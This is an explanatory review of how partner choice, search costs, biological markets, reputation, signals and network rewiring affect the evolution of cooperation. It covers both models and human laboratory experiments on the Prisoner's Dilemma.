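| Expected lifetime (rounds) | Highest search cost worth paying if s = 0.5 | If s = 0.1 | If everyone is alike |
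|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 50 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 0 |

If everyone makes the same effort, a player gains nothing by leaving a partner, however long players live. Models that ignore differences between individuals therefore leave out the reason to be choosy. McNamara and Leimar, in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, argue more generally that even small differences can change the nature of a game.

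### Why choosiness rewards effort

Now suppose that everyone makes an effort of 1 and leaves any partner who gives less. A player who gives only 0.9 saves 0.19 per round but needs a new partner after every round. With a lifetime of 50 rounds, this player does worse than by giving 1 if each search for a partner lowers their payoff by more than about 0.2. The other player would lose 0.3 per round for about 25 rounds by staying, so they do better by leaving as long as a search lowers their payoff by less than 7.6.

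Search costs therefore have to lie within a range. If they are too low, players can give too little and move on, as defectors did in the earlier models, and if they are too high, nobody leaves and lazy players keep their partners. For a player who makes no effort, the range runs from 1.04, the cost of starting over that deterred cheating in the running example, to about 76.

Choosiness can raise effort as well as maintain it, but only if some players already give more than the rest. If 5% of the pool gives 1.1 and everyone else gives 1, players benefit from holding out for a generous partner as long as the search cost is below 0.38. If only 0.5% are that generous, the search cost must be below 0.04. Once enough players hold out, generous players keep their partners while others lose theirs, so effort rises. If mutation then produces players who give still more, the process can repeat.

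Mutation also helps protect choosiness from indirect invasion. If nobody gives less than 1, players who accept any partner do as well as choosy ones, but if mutation keeps producing lazy players, the tolerant players do worse. McNamara and colleagues find that the level of cooperation a population reaches depends heavily on how much variation mutation and similar processes maintain. They also find that long lives favour cooperation.

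Earlier, in 1998, Tom Sherratt and Gilbert Roberts also modelled how generosity and choosiness evolve together. In a related model where players know something about each other's past behaviour, *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports that choosy strategies made up about half the population and that cooperation averaged 88%. Cooperation was higher in runs where more of the strategies were both choosy and willing to cooperate. The roughly even split is harder to interpret, because mutation alone might produce it if choosiness rarely made much difference to payoffs.

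### Supply and demand

If partners can leave for a better offer, the value of a player's offer depends on what others offer. In 1994 and 1995, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed this idea into the theory of biological markets, in which animals trade goods or services and the scarcer side gets better terms.

Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit of benefit to provide a service worth 3 to a customer, who gives food or grooming in return. Any return worth between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. If there are few helpers, customers compete for them by offering more, and the return rises towards 3. If helpers are plentiful, a customer can go elsewhere, and the return falls towards 1. The service produces a total gain of 2 in both cases, but the two sides share it differently.

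*Nothing better to do?* (Ecoffet, Bredeche and André, 2021) cites two examples that fit this theory. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, their clients. Clients are pickier when cleaners are common and tolerate more cheating when cleaners are rare. Vervet monkeys groom others in exchange for access to food, and groom for longer when they have fewer partners to choose from.

However, a trade that benefits both sides may not last. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that a partner may reject a beneficial trade for a better one elsewhere, and that animals cannot sign binding contracts. If the customer in the example can take the service without paying, and the helper can take the payment without providing the service, each does better by withholding. At a payment of 2, both earn 1 from an honest trade and nothing if both withhold, so the trade is a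 Prisoner's Dilemma with somewhat different payoffs for each side. The trade is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma if either side can withhold its part until the other delivers.

A game is also not a Prisoner's Dilemma if a player with an uncooperative partner does better by cooperating. *Why humans might help strangers* contrasts the Prisoner's Dilemma with the snowdrift game, where this is the case because S is greater than P. For example, two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each rather dig alone than stay there. Partner choice can still matter in such games, because each player would like a partner who does more of the work.

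### How can either trait get started?

Choosiness and effort each seem unable to spread until the other is common. Choosy players gain nothing by switching partners if nobody makes any effort, and making an effort only leaves a player worse off if nobody is choosy.

Reciprocity requires both an ability to help and an ability to respond to help. In *Mechanistic constraints and the unlikely evolution of reciprocal cooperation*, André (2014) suggests, based on models and simulations, that the two are highly unlikely to emerge together. This might explain why biologists have found few clear cases of reciprocity in other animals even though many models predict it.

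In *Contingency in the Evolutionary Emergence of Reciprocal Cooperation*, André (2015) works out what reciprocity would need to start gradually. Behaviour must vary, and some cooperation must already exist for other reasons. Others' cooperation must also already be somewhat conditional, which is the hardest condition to meet. André argues that these conditions help explain where reciprocity does occur. For example, primates may have begun by grooming relatives, and people with joint projects that benefited everyone who took part.

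André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, turns the argument into a test of whether a new conditional strategy is likely to evolve. The new strategy must earn more among the existing players than they do. It must also earn more than the simpler strategies that always do what it does only under some conditions. Otherwise, one of those simpler strategies would probably appear and spread first, because it requires less of a change.

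Choosiness can pass this test if efforts already vary. In the pool with efforts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a lifetime of 50 and a search cost of 1, a player who stays only with the most generous third receives about 4.2 per round after search costs. A player who always stays receives about 3, and one who always leaves receives about 2. If everyone makes the same effort, choosy players gain nothing, so choosiness fails the test.

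Tit-for-Tat fails among unconditional defectors because it earns less than they do. André concludes that reciprocal cooperation cannot evolve in a true Prisoner's Dilemma and requires some immediate interest in cooperating. This conflicts with Graser and colleagues' simulations, in which populations escape defection after a harmless variant spreads by chance. André accepts that such escapes are possible but considers the forces behind them too weak to matter unless all other forces are very weak too. The disagreement is partly about where new strategies come from. A complicated rule may have to evolve genetically in small steps, each of which must be advantageous, whereas a person can think of the whole rule at once.

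The simulations of McNamara and colleagues show another way cooperation can begin, because effort and choosiness rose together from an uncooperative start. When effort is graded, mutants who give a little lose very little, and they give others a reason to search. If 5% of players make an effort of 0.2, which lowers their own payoff by only 0.04 per round, and the rest make none, a player gains by leaving a partner who makes no effort as long as searching lowers its payoff by less than 0.76. This works only if mutation produces enough of these low-effort players, since selection initially acts against them.

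### Too few alternatives

Even if some players already cooperate, they may have few options to choose between. Ecoffet and colleagues note that biologists have found partner choice in mating, grooming and exchanges between species, but have never demonstrated it in the group hunts of chimpanzees, lions or other non-human animals. They suggest that a hunter needs both a partner and prey, and that prey is often missing.

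Their simulations place 100 players among a number of patches of food. In each time step, every player looks at all the patches and moves to the one it prefers, taking into account how many players are there and how much effort they made in the previous step. Players cannot adjust their own effort to that of others, which rules out retaliation. The payoff is

crowding factor × (5 × own effort + 5 × average effort of the others − ½ × own effort²).

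A player who ignores the effect on others does best at an effort of 5, but a group does best if everyone makes an effort of 10. Choosing between these two levels is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At the ideal group size, T is 62.5, R is 50, P is 37.5 and S is 25. Below 5, however, a player gains by making more effort. The model also adds random differences to each player's effort. It therefore starts with variation and some cooperation for selfish reasons, two of the things André considers necessary, and tests whether partner choice can then raise effort above 5.

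The crowding factor is 1 when two players share a patch, but about 0.61 when a player is alone or there are three. Effort rose above the selfish level only when there were at least 50 patches, enough for everyone to pair up. With fewer, most patches already have too many players, so a player who attracts another by being generous only makes the crowding worse. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this with lionesses, which often hunt in groups larger than the ideal size because the extra lionesses have no better option than to join.

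Too few players can also prevent cooperation. With 20 patches, cooperation evolved only when there were more than two players but fewer than 40. More patches raised the upper limit. Cooperation did not evolve when the ideal group had three or more members, because one player's effort then has less influence on how attractive the group is. It also failed to evolve when crowding did not matter, because attracting others then had no benefit.

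Cooperation fell when moving was costly, whereas earlier models needed some cost to stop defectors from cheating and moving on. The results probably differ because players have different information. In the earlier models, players learn how a new partner behaves only by playing, so a defector can exploit each new partner for at least one round. Here, players can see how much effort others have just made before joining them, so they can avoid a lazy player without being exploited first. Free movement then mainly helps players leave lazy partners.

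Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people cooperate more than other animals partly because human intelligence creates more opportunities, and so more competition for partners. The simulations support the role of opportunities, at least for pairs, though many human projects involve more than two people. They do not test whether intelligence increased those opportunities.

### Competing to be chosen

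When players choose the most generous partner available, potential partners must compete to be more generous than one another. Roberts called this competitive altruism in 1998, and Pat Barclay and others have since applied the idea to people.

Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) explain in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* that the best partner in a population may be irrelevant to most players, because a player who stays with a partner gives up only the payoff from the best alternative who would accept them. A generous reputation therefore improves a player's options, while a reputation for punishing can drive good partners away.

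Arai and colleagues tested part of this with 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan, who played a game in which one person trusts another with money and can punish a poor return. In both countries, those who thought that people around them could easily find new partners returned more and punished less. Participants noticed a hint in the experiment about whether partners could switch, but it made no such difference. The result is therefore a correlation with beliefs people already held, and people with different beliefs may also differ in other ways.

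Competition can also lead players to give too much. In *Why cooperation is not running away* (2019), Geoffroy, Baumard and André model players who accept or reject each other, and whose choosiness does not depend on their own effort. If new partners are easy to find, players do better by holding out for someone slightly more generous than average. Anyone who falls short of the rising standard is left without a partner and gets nothing, so players do better to meet it as long as partnership brings any net benefit.

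In the graded running example, both pressures push effort past the efficient level of 1.5. If players lose nothing by changing partners, effort rises to 3, where both partners earn 0, the same as if they had never cooperated. Each would be better off if both gave less, but a player who cuts back alone loses its partner.

The outcome changes if players can adjust their choosiness to their own effort. A generous player can then insist on a generous partner, while one who gives less has to accept less. As search becomes free, players end up with partners who give as much as they do. A pair who both give 2 earn 2 each, while a pair who both give 1.5 earn 2.25 each, so players no longer gain from the extra generosity. Geoffroy and colleagues find that partner choice then leads to the efficient level of giving.

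This is again assortment, now by how much effort players make. If each extra unit of a player's effort brings r extra units from its partner, the player does best at an effort of 1.5r. At r = 0 it gives nothing, and at r = 1 it gives the efficient amount. In the all-or-nothing version, r had to exceed 1/3 for cooperation to benefit a player. Here any assortment supports a little effort, because the first bit of effort reduces the player's own payoff so little.

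Even fixed choosiness may not evolve to the extreme. The review published with the paper identifies two restraints already in the model of McNamara and colleagues. Players may die while searching, so turning down a decent partner is risky. The matching pool is also less generous than the population as a whole, as in the all-or-nothing models.

Organisms in nature do not usually seem to be too generous. *Ecology and the evolution of cooperation by partner choice and reciprocity* (Fuentes, 2025) starts from the observation that they help each other less than would be best for their population. This could be because the restraints on generosity are strong, or because most animals have too few alternative partners for competition to begin.

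Partner choice may also reduce some kinds of help. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* distinguishes help that benefits the helper because somebody sees it from help that benefits the helper because the helper needs the recipient to do well. The second kind is worthwhile even if the recipient never learns of it. A player with only one possible partner has a stake in that partner's welfare, but the stake shrinks when the partner is easy to replace. Players who can choose their partners may therefore become more generous when others are watching and less generous when nobody is.

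## Does it help to know something about a stranger?

Players in the matching pool usually know nothing about one another, so a defector can leave a partner and start again with no reputation. Even incomplete information makes this harder. Suppose cooperators help every new partner except those they know to be defectors. Without the extra 1 in the running example, cooperators in a mostly cooperative population earn 2 per encounter. A defector earns 3 when its partner doesn't know about it and 0 when the partner does, so it earns less than cooperators on average if partners know about it more than a third of the time. In any donation game this threshold is c/b, the same as for assortment.

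A player can learn about a stranger from a record of how it treated others, from a signal it sends to influence how others treat it, or from a visible mark such as a colour or an accent. A defector has to cooperate to earn a good record and may have to give up some of its payoff to send a signal, but it can often acquire a mark without giving up anything.

### Choosing whom to help

The simplest records reduce a player's past to a score. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts simulates 10,000 players in groups of 100. On its turn, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff so that another member of its group gains 2. A player's score is 1 if it gave on its latest turn, −1 if it refused and 0 if it has not had a turn yet. Each player follows one of four strategies: give to anyone, give unless the recipient's score is negative, give only if the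 recipient's score is positive, or never give.

In one version of the model, each giver gets a random recipient. In the other, a player can draw others from its group until it finds one with a positive score. If it finds none after about as many draws as the group has players, it keeps the last one drawn and follows its usual strategy. Choosing a recipient doesn't help players who never give.

Players gave on 52% of turns when the recipient was assigned and on 96% when the recipient was chosen. Cooperation was just as high when the population started with only defectors. It was also just as high when each player had only about one turn as giver and one as recipient in its lifetime, so recipients repaying their own helpers cannot explain it.

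When recipients are assigned, a player who draws a defector can refuse to help, but then its own score turns negative and others may refuse to help it. In the running example, a player saves 1 by refusing but loses 3 by missing a single gift. Players therefore do better to help everyone, and once they do, defectors receive as much as anybody else, give nothing and spread. A player who can choose its recipient helps a cooperator instead, which keeps its own score positive and leaves the defector with nothing. In Roberts's simulations, the average score of those who received help was −0.13 with assigned recipients and 0.92 with chosen ones.

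Another solution is a more careful record, which theorists call standing. It excuses a player for refusing someone who has refused others:

| Type of record | Recipient assigned | Recipient chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal counts against a player | 52% | 96% |
| Refusing a defector does not count | 85% | 96% |

Standing requires observers to know about the recipient's past as well as the giver's, but this extra knowledge hardly matters once players can choose their partners. That is useful if people do not keep such careful records. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments have produced mixed results on whether people distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

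Players need enough potential partners to choose from. Cooperation was still 95% in groups of ten but fell to 71% in groups of four, where a player may find no cooperator to give to.

Roberts's model also avoids a problem with two-way games, in which defectors want to choose cooperators too. In this model only givers choose, and defectors give nothing, so they cannot seek out cooperators to exploit. But givers have little to gain from choosing well, because a giver loses 1 whoever receives the gift. That may explain why, as mentioned earlier, about half the players were choosy when choosiness could evolve.

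When Roberts made each rejection halve a player's chance of completing its turn, cooperation was still 80% and 43% of players were choosy. When each rejection cut the chance to a tenth, the figures were 72% and 37%. These penalties are milder than they look because Roberts adds 1 to a player's payoff for every turn it completes. This cancels what a player loses by giving, so a giver who misses its turn loses only a chance to improve its score.

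In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator has a much stronger reason to consult records, since it earns 3 more with a cooperative partner than with a defector. Roberts and colleagues treat this incentive as the main difference between two theories that researchers often confuse. In indirect reciprocity, an observer gives up some of its own payoff to reward someone who has helped others, whereas in reputation-based partner choice, it picks the helper as a partner because it expects to benefit.

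### Reputation in a network

In the rewiring model of Santos and colleagues, a player who drops a defector links to one of the defector's other neighbours without knowing how that neighbour behaves. *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks* (Fu, Hauert and colleagues, 2008) lets players use reputations instead. A player either copies a partner's strategy or drops its least reputable partner. A player who drops a partner then links to either the most reputable of its partners' partners or a random member of the population.

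Cooperation did much better with reputations than without them. It also tended to be higher when players chose new partners more often from their partners' partners instead of at random. Even with reputations, as in the earlier model, players had to switch partners more often for cooperation to thrive when they had more links or when defecting had a higher payoff.

Choosing by reputation also makes networks very unequal. A follow-up paper, *Partner Selection Shapes the Strategic and Topological Evolution of Cooperation* (Du and Fu, 2011), found that a few successful players gained many partners, and that players with few links copied them. This favours cooperation because cooperators attract more partners and so earn more.

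Reputations can also guide defectors to victims. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016) places players on a grid and lets them look for new partners either nearby or, at a cost, anywhere. With probability p, a search finds the player with the highest reputation within range; otherwise it finds a random one. The player it finds always accepts the link. Cooperation generally rose with p. But even where defectors were rare, the defectors who searched the whole grid often outnumbered those who searched nearby, because they could find reputable cooperators anywhere.

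Better information also made long searches less worthwhile. In one set of simulations, cooperators who searched the whole grid were most common when p was only 0.15. When p was 0.5, they drove out the defectors but were then replaced by cooperators who searched nearby, who could now find good partners without a long search.

### Signals and mimics

A stranger with no record may still show signs of being trustworthy. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where trust matters, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, restate the argument in evolutionary terms. Acting unselfishly lowers a player's payoff, but being committed to acting unselfishly can raise it, because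 others then treat the player differently, for instance by choosing it as a partner. The argument works only if others can tell who is committed.

In the running example, cooperators who recognise one another and pair up earn 3, and the defectors left over earn 1. A defector who could blush at will would pair with a cooperator and earn 4. As these mimics spread, blushing becomes a less reliable sign of a cooperator, until choosing a partner who blushes is no better than being matched at random. Frank's argument therefore works only if defectors can't easily fake the signal.

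Signals are often said to be reliable because they are costly, but Roberts and colleagues call it a misconception that the cost itself keeps them honest. Signallers of one type must gain more from the signal than those of another. Suppose players who don't signal are left with one another and earn 1 per round, and the expected lifetime is 50 rounds. If players must signal anew to each partner, a cooperator gains 2 per round for about 25 rounds, or 50 in total, while a defector gains 3 once before its partner leaves. At any price between 3 and 50, cooperators will pay for the signal and defectors won't. (A gift worth 1.04 was enough in the earlier calculation because it only had to make cheating less profitable than cooperating, whereas here the price must make a defector prefer not to signal at all.)

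Suppose a player can buy a badge once and use it for life. A cooperator gains 2 per round for 50 rounds, or 100 in total, but a defector who keeps finding new victims gains 3 per round, or 150 in total. A defector is therefore willing to pay any price that a cooperator is, and raising the price drives out the cooperators first.

A lasting badge could still work if cooperators also got some satisfaction from mutual cooperation that defectors did not. Holdahl and Wu (2026), in *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves before the other. An institution charges a fee to enter a special zone or sells a costly label, and sets the terms so that only conditional cooperators want to pay. They show that this can help conditional cooperators prevail, though the result depends on that psychological satisfaction.

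Visible marks that take no effort to display are the easiest to copy. If all cooperators happen to be red and choose only red partners, they are safe only until a red defector appears and spreads among them. *Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation* (Griffiths, 2008) combines marks with records of past behaviour, and its intended uses include online trading and file-sharing networks.

### How a letter nobody can check still helps

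Without any information, players in the pool can't tell someone whose partner has died from someone who has just cheated and left. That is why, in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model, they can't all cooperate from the first round. *Social Norms and Voluntary Cooperations* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Fujiwara-Greve and Suzuki, 2007) considered letters showing that a partnership had ended for an unavoidable reason. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2008) showed that much less information is enough for everyone to cooperate from the first round.

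In the 2008 model, each player decides after every round whether to stay and whether to give their partner a letter. A letter is valid for one round. New partners can see whether a player has one, but can't verify anything it says about the old partnership. Players write letters only after a round in which both cooperated. If two strangers both have letters, they cooperate at once. Otherwise, they go through the usual trust-building phase.

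A player who cheats gets no letter and therefore can't skip the trust-building phase with its next partner. Cheating does not pay as long as

T + δ × (expected future payoff without a letter) ≤ expected future payoff of two partners who both have letters.

Letters help most when lives are short. At a lifetime of about three rounds, where q is 0.45, trust-building players without letters need two opening rounds of defection and average 1.41 per round. With letters, some pairs can skip the opening defection and the rest need only one round of it, and the average rises to 1.94. At a lifetime of 50 rounds, letters raise the average only from 2.92 to 2.94, because players seldom have to start over.

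These figures apply when newcomers start without letters. If newcomers have them too, everyone in the pool has one except those who have cheated. In the running example at a lifetime of 50, everybody can then cooperate from the first round and average 3. A cheat would gain 1 but lose about 2 by having to go through an opening round of defection. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues compare letters with diplomas and college recommendations, which can shorten the time a new employee needs to win an employer's trust if employers take them seriously.

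The system depends on partners not writing letters during the opening phase. If they did, a player could defect for one round, collect a letter, leave and exploit the next letter-holder. Writing a letter also doesn't affect the writer's payoff, so in practice a cheat might be able to buy one. In *Voluntarily separable repeated Prisonerʼs Dilemma with reference letters* (2012), the published version of the paper, partners write letters voluntarily even when doing so lowers their payoff somewhat.

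### When a good name misleads

Records can be wrong. Suppose each player's record has the same chance of being wrong, and cooperators help only those with good records. When nearly everyone cooperates and 20% of records are wrong, a cooperator earns 80% of the usual 2, or 1.6, while a defector passes for a cooperator 20% of the time and earns 0.6. The two earn the same at an error rate of 40%. Real populations may tolerate fewer errors, because one error can cause another. If every refusal counts against a player, someone who refuses a cooperator because of a false record gets a bad record too, and others then refuse that player.

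Old records can also hide a recent switch to defection. Khoo and colleagues measure reputation by how many times a player has ever cooperated, so someone who cooperates 100 times and then starts defecting keeps all 100 points, and a new cooperator needs more than 100 rounds to overtake them. Suppose instead that reputations lose a tenth of their value each round and each act of cooperation adds 1 point. A long-standing cooperator then has about 10 points, and if they start defecting, a newcomer who always cooperates overtakes them after seven rounds. People seem to consider both recent and older behaviour. In a laboratory study summarised in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), participants combined a partner's last action with an average of the partner's whole history.

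Long memories also let players build up a good reputation and then exploit it. Suppose anyone who has given on at least half of their last ten turns counts as a cooperator. A player who gives every other time receives as much help as one who always gives but gives up half as much, and so earns 2.5 per round instead of 2. Roberts points out that some earlier models with cumulative scores had this weakness, because players could benefit from cooperating only while their own scores were poor. If only the latest turn counts, as in Roberts's own model, the player who gives every other time is in good standing only half the time and earns 1. But a single accidental refusal then cancels a long history of giving.

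Even a score based on the latest turn can't deter a player from defecting if it knows it will soon have no use for a good reputation. More generally, Roberts and colleagues note that choosing partners by reputation assumes that past help predicts future help. They consider this reasonable if the help reflects a lasting ability or a stable interest in the other player's welfare, or if a player loses something by changing its behaviour.

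Finally, it takes effort to find out about a stranger. Suppose checking a partner lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.3 in the running example, and cooperators refuse to play with defectors they discover, which leaves both with 1. Checking then saves the cooperator 1 whenever the partner is a defector, so it is worthwhile only if more than 30% of the population defects. If every cooperator checked, defectors would earn 1, and cooperators would earn more than that once they made up more than 15% of the population. When cooperators make up more than 70%, however, they have no reason to check, and unchecked defectors earn 1 more than they do. The two types earn the same, 2.1, when 70% of players cooperate and just under half of the cooperators check. Reducing the effort of checking raises the share of cooperators at this balance, but some defectors remain as long as checking takes any effort.

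## Do people cooperate more when they can choose partners?

In most laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when they can choose whom they play with. The size of the increase depends on the comparison condition and on whether players can leave a particular defector soon enough. Participants usually play anonymously by computer and earn money according to their points, so defecting earns them more in any single round.

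### Leaving a partner

The closest test of the 2014 model of Izquierdo and colleagues is *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, in which Bo-Yu Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment with 264 students in Beijing. The payoffs were 5, 4, 2 and 1, as Zhang and colleagues set them out, which is the running example with 1 more added throughout. Participants knew that play would stop at a random point between rounds 60 and 80, and Zhang and colleagues analysed only the first 60 rounds. They compared three conditions:

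| Condition | When a partnership ended | Cooperation in rounds 1–10 | In rounds 51–60 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting pairs | By chance, with probability 1/6 after each round | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Option to leave | By the same chance, or when either player left | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| New partners | After every round | 39% | 28% | 32% |

People who could leave their partners cooperated far more than people who changed partners every round, but their partnerships could also last, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to leave. They cooperated 16 percentage points less than people in lasting pairs, and only this comparison isolates that effect. By contrast, the option to leave never reduced cooperation in Graser and colleagues' simulations. The experiment fits the older worry that defectors can escape retaliation by leaving. However, each of the two conditions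 without the option to leave had only one group of students, so an unusually cooperative group in lasting pairs could account for part of the 16-point gap.

By a statistical test, 85% of participants were more likely to leave their partner after a defection than after cooperation. Players ended 10% of pairs in which both had cooperated, 56% of pairs in which only one had, and 67% of pairs in which both had defected. When only one player had cooperated, though, the defector chose to leave about as often as the cooperator (35% and 33% of the time), so some players did defect and move on.

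The model predicted more cooperation than the students showed. At q = 5/6, the 2014 formula gives a stable mixture with 82% cooperators, and Zhang and colleagues derive the same figure. They attribute the shortfall to how players respond to defectors. The model's players always leave a defector, while real players often stayed and sometimes defected in return, as Tit-for-Tat would. Cooperation also hardly changed over 60 rounds, although the model predicts a rise from 56%. The steady level is evidence that cooperation and defection can coexist for 40 minutes, but not that the students had reached the model's equilibrium.

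### Changing neighbours

In most network experiments, a player has several neighbours and must either cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. For cooperation to evolve on a fixed network under this constraint, the theory of Ohtsuki and colleagues requires the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost (b/c) to exceed the number of neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested this rule on people in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*. They found that cooperation stayed high when the condition held and declined when it did not.

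Cooperation might survive where the condition fails if players can change their links. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) examined such a case with nearly 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data and described the game in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Groups averaged 20 people, each of whom started with about four neighbours. A cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 100, so b/c was only 2. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, which makes five rounds on average. Players saw what each neighbour had done in the previous round.

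Between rounds, the computer picked some pairs of players at random and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That player could then make or break the link between them. Cooperation stayed high when the computer picked 30% of all pairs. When it picked 10%, cooperation declined, just as it did on fixed networks and on networks that the experimenters reshuffled every round. Players mostly broke links with defectors and made links with cooperators, as in the rewiring models.

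Losing a link may also have made defectors more cooperative. David Rand told the Harvard Gazette (2011) that initially uncooperative people were twice as likely to become cooperative after others had shunned them. Shunning was not random, however, so the people who were shunned may have differed from other defectors in other ways.

### Why slow updating worked in one experiment and not in another

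Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, reached a different conclusion about speed. Their groups of 24 played 12 rounds with T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1, and everybody started with five neighbours. Players could see up to five previous choices of everyone in the group, under anonymous labels. They could drop any neighbour, but they needed the other player's consent to form a new link. Depending on the condition, players could change links every round, every three rounds or only once, halfway through, and could make one, three or five changes each time.

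Wang and colleagues found that when players could change partners at least every three rounds, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed in the final rounds. On fixed networks, cooperation declined. Allowing a single change every three rounds was enough to clearly raise cooperation, and allowing more frequent changes added progressively less. They found no sign of the critical updating speed that some theoretical models predict.

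Players in Rand's slow condition actually made more decisions about links than players in Wang's. Each chosen pair gives one player one decision, so in a group of n people the average player makes (n − 1)/2 decisions per round, multiplied by the share of pairs the computer picks:

| Experiment | Condition | Link decisions per player per round | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | 10% of pairs | About 1 | Declined |
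| Rand and colleagues | 30% of pairs | About 3 | Stayed high |
| Wang and colleagues | One change every three rounds | About 0.3 | Stayed high until near the end |
| Wang and colleagues | Five changes every round | Up to 5 | Stayed high until near the end |

The most likely explanation is that Wang's players could choose which players to make decisions about. Suppose a cooperator in Rand's slow condition wants to drop a particular defector. Each round, the computer has a 10% chance of picking that pair, and when it does, it lets the cooperator rather than the defector decide half the time. The cooperator has a 5% chance per round of getting to drop the defector, or about 23% over five rounds. In Wang's experiment, the same player could drop the defector at the next opportunity, at most three rounds away.

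Payoffs probably matter less, because in both games a player who defects against a cooperator gains as much as two cooperators gain over two defectors. But Rand's players could also attach themselves to someone without that person's consent, and they knew less about potential partners. Wang's players were far more experienced, since only 108 people filled all the places in 94 games, about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues credit free choice and mutual consent, but because the experiments differ in so many ways, we cannot tell from the data how much each difference contributed.

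Moving around in space gives people even less control over individual relationships. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, moving did not raise cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating defectors.

### Can links change too fast?

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) repeated Rand's game at nine speeds, ranging from the computer picking no pairs to picking all of them. Each of the 1,529 players joined one of 90 groups, which averaged 17 members. They played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. About 65% of people cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best when the computer picked 70% of pairs, and it fell at 0%, 30% and 100%.

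In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, when 30% of pairs came up for a possible change each round, links between cooperators and defectors formed faster than they broke. Players with few links accepted almost anyone and became pickier only as they gained more. At 100%, every pair came up in every round, and cooperators could not drop defectors as fast as defectors reconnected. Chance decided which player in each pair could act, so a defector whom a cooperator had just dropped had a 50% chance of restoring the link in the next round, with or without the cooperator's consent. In Pacheco and colleagues' linking model too, defectors resist cooperation better when they can replace lost links quickly. Shirado and colleagues expect that requiring mutual consent would have changed their results. Such a rule may be why Wang's fastest conditions did not harm cooperation.

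Cooperation fell at 30% here but stayed high at 30% in Rand's experiment, which had the same payoffs and almost the same rules. This is harder to explain. One possible reason is that the games differed in length, since a slow decline that is clear over 15 rounds may hardly show in games that last five on average. Shirado and colleagues ran ten groups at each speed and put more weight on the rise and fall in cooperation than on the exact position of the peak.

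### Why people keep defectors as neighbours

Cooperators in Wang's experiment seldom dropped defectors, unlike cooperators in the rewiring models, who drop them whenever they can. Only 10% of players' link changes were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors offered them. Cooperators avoided defectors mainly by not forming links with them. Defectors added to this separation by offering links to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators, perhaps because a refused offer used up one of their changes.

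The payoffs explain much of this. Dropping a defector saved a cooperator 1 point per round, but a link to another cooperator brought 4. With few changes available, adding a cooperator was the better use of one. Defectors had no reason to drop anyone, since even another defector was worth 1 point. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a version that made defectors more expensive neighbours:

| | Original game | Modified game |
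|---|---|---|
| T: defecting on a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| R: mutual cooperation | 4 | 4 |
| P: mutual defection | 1 | −1 |
| S: cooperating with a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Deletions as a share of link changes | 10% | 22% |

Dropping a defector now saved 5 points, more than a new cooperator would bring. Although the change also made cooperating riskier, cooperation came close to 100% and lasted almost to the end. In seven of the nine groups that could change links, it exceeded 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds. Nine groups is a small sample, but the result fits the linking models, in which the absolute value of a link matters as well as the ranking of T, R, P and S.

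Having too few partner changes cannot be the whole explanation. In the fastest versions of the original game, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round, so players had nobody left to add and could have dropped defectors without losing anything. When a few people began to defect, many cooperators defected in return instead of dropping them, and cooperation collapsed.

People also value connections for reasons other than cooperation. In an experiment with 1,080 participants, *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* found that people sought out wealthier partners and gave up more to cooperate with them to keep the connection. This increased inequality in the network.

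### Does choice work without reputations?

Cooperation might be high on changing networks because players can leave their partners, or because they know how others have behaved. In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, David Melamed and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 2,675 people. They varied whether the links between players could change and how much players knew about others' reputations. Reputations influenced whom people chose, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether links could change.

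*Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* disputes that conclusion, arguing that players in the condition without reputations still had some information about others. In an earlier experiment where players had no information about others, cooperation declined rapidly. The two results are compatible, because a leave-if-cheated player doesn't need reputations but does need to know which neighbour defected.

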